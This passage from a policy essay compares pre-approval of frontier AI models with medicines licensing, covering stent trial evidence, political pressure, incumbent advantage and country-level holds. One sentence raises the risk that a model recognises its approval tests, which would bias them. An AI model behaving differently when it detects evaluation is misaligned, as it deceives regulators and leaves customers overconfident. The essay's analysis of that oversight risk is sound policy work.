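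Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some of the costs of approval. But Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found evidence for part of the argument in the market for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. Between 2004 and 2013, both the EU and the United States checked that stents were safe, but only the United States also required proof that they were effective. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

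European doctors also knew less about the stents they were using. Companies had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved, and the European trials were much smaller. When a stent already on sale in Europe went through an American trial, European doctors gradually used it more, and their use became steadier. Neither happened with stents outside those trials. Doctors learned practically nothing from using the stents, probably because nobody was systematically linking each stent to the patient's outcome.

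Grennan and Town estimated that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible, while Europe would have gained from trials at least 16 months longer. Good monitoring after approval could have justified shorter trials. However, the study compares two levels of testing for effectiveness, so it is little help in deciding how much safety testing to require.

A British hospital or bank would plausibly adopt an approved model more readily than an unapproved one, though nobody has tested this. That trust would be deserved only if the tests behind the approval were reliable. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the experiments are unbiased and that nobody can anticipate them, and a model that recognises tests may violate both assumptions. Approval based on tests the model recognised could make customers overconfident, which would be worse than leaving them suspicious.

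### Vague standards and political pressure

The American government's holds on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in mid-2026 gave opponents of pre-approval new examples to cite. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that officials kept models off the market although "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The industry had no public standard to meet and no formal way to challenge the holds. Cato fears that a government with such discretion will punish companies it dislikes, especially when their products can express opinions.

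This is a good criticism of what happened in Washington, but a much weaker one of medicines licensing. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, yet concedes that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that a system set up by Congress would publish its reasons and allow appeals. The MHRA also publishes its reasons for refusals, and a company can take its case to the CHM, a review panel and finally a court.

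An AI authority could copy those procedures straight away, but not the experience behind them. "Benefits outweigh risks" is a vague test, but drug companies can predict how the MHRA will apply it because regulators have published detailed guidelines and made thousands of decisions. The first AI developers to apply would have no such guidelines or decisions to consult. The authority could at least publish the level of each dangerous capability at which it would refuse approval, though it would have to keep some of its tests secret.

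In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, Castro argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs the government's permission. Castro says Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have looked very different if officials could also have held up the company's commercial releases. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent bodies, rather than a regulator under White House control, to set standards and audit companies.

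Independent advice makes it harder to block a drug for political reasons, because a minister who wanted to do so would have to explain why the CHM's experts were wrong. It also makes approval easier, because officials who share the blame with outside advisers have less reason to stall. Seidman quotes an FDA official who said that the agency sought outside advice to share a responsibility too heavy for it to bear alone.

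The MHRA has limited legal protection from political pressure. In Britain the licensing authority is legally a minister, and ministers appoint the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM). Medicines decisions stay mostly free of politics through custom, and because few politicians care which blood pressure tablet is approved. Many would care about a frontier model, because they might want to use it themselves or to please the US government by approving an American one. An AI authority would therefore need stronger legal independence than the MHRA has, with a board that ministers could not dismiss for an unwelcome decision.

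Castro also compares AI models to publishing and speech, which democracies don't normally require people to submit for approval. Drug regulators have no experience of judging products that express views. China's registration system shows that the worry about controlling speech is reasonable. The best safeguard would be a closed list of grounds for refusal, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a ban on considering a model's lawful opinions. This would not satisfy people who object to any prior approval of speech, but it would give courts definite limits to enforce.

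### Incumbents and defenders

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that big companies can pay lawyers and wait out delays, whereas start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. Experience with medicines mostly supports this. A study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status* examined 884 applications to the FDA between 1990 and 2004. Companies in the top 15% for scientific standing spent roughly 200 fewer days in review than a company of middling status, and the difference seemed to have little to do with the drug's quality. Mulligan found that when the United States eased its rules for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

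A capability threshold would exempt most small developers, and fee waivers would help those above it. The authority could also publish its decision times for each applicant, so outsiders could see whether famous companies were getting quicker answers. Open-weight developers would still lose the most, because their products are the hardest to approve. This would reduce competition, and the authority would have to decide whether that was worth accepting for dangerous models.

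Castro argues that governments should protect against cyberattacks by fixing insecure, outdated software instead of suppressing the models, because criminals already break into hospitals and businesses without advanced AI. Governments should certainly fix the software, but repairs take time, which a hold on general release can provide. If security teams get the model during the hold, as *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also recommends, *b* falls because the most valuable users are no longer waiting. The hold also prevents more harm, because attackers will find fewer weaknesses once they get the model.

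The list of defenders would have to be short enough to prevent leaks, a problem regulators don't have when they let some patients have a drug early. It would probably include large hospitals and banks but leave out a village surgery running the same vulnerable software.

### Holding a model in one country

Castro warns that American pre-approval would burden American companies while foreign developers kept releasing models. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer to put at a disadvantage, so British users would bear most of the burden of a British hold.

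The larger problem is that a hold in one country prevents much less harm. In the earlier example, a 60-day hold prevented an expected £540m of damage and cost £180m. Suppose 90% of the damage would come from people who could get the model elsewhere, because they live abroad or can disguise their location. A hold in Britain alone would then prevent only £54m of damage, so it would fail the test by a wide margin.

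It could still be worthwhile if it led the developer to fix the model everywhere, but on those figures the chance of that would have to be at least 26%. A threat to withhold approval might achieve this if the authority had found a specific fault that the developer could repair in a few weeks, but would be much less likely to if officials simply wanted more time. The calculation is also more favourable when a model, like a drug, mainly harms its own users, for example by giving dangerous medical advice.

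Holding back a model will not make anyone safer if a rival sells an equally dangerous one in Britain, because customers will switch to it. The authority would have to assess comparable models together or be able to suspend the one already on sale. But it should not treat a rival's release as a sufficient reason for approval, because the least careful developer would then set the standard for all of them.

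A British authority that held back a model while Americans used it would learn very little unless it tested the model itself or had access to American incident reports. British users would go without the model in the meantime. European patients benefited from American stent trials, and Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would have been 6.4% worse off in this market without them, but doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers may move their work to places where compliance is cheaper, and argues that common requirements matter more for AI than for medicines because the harm can spread across borders.
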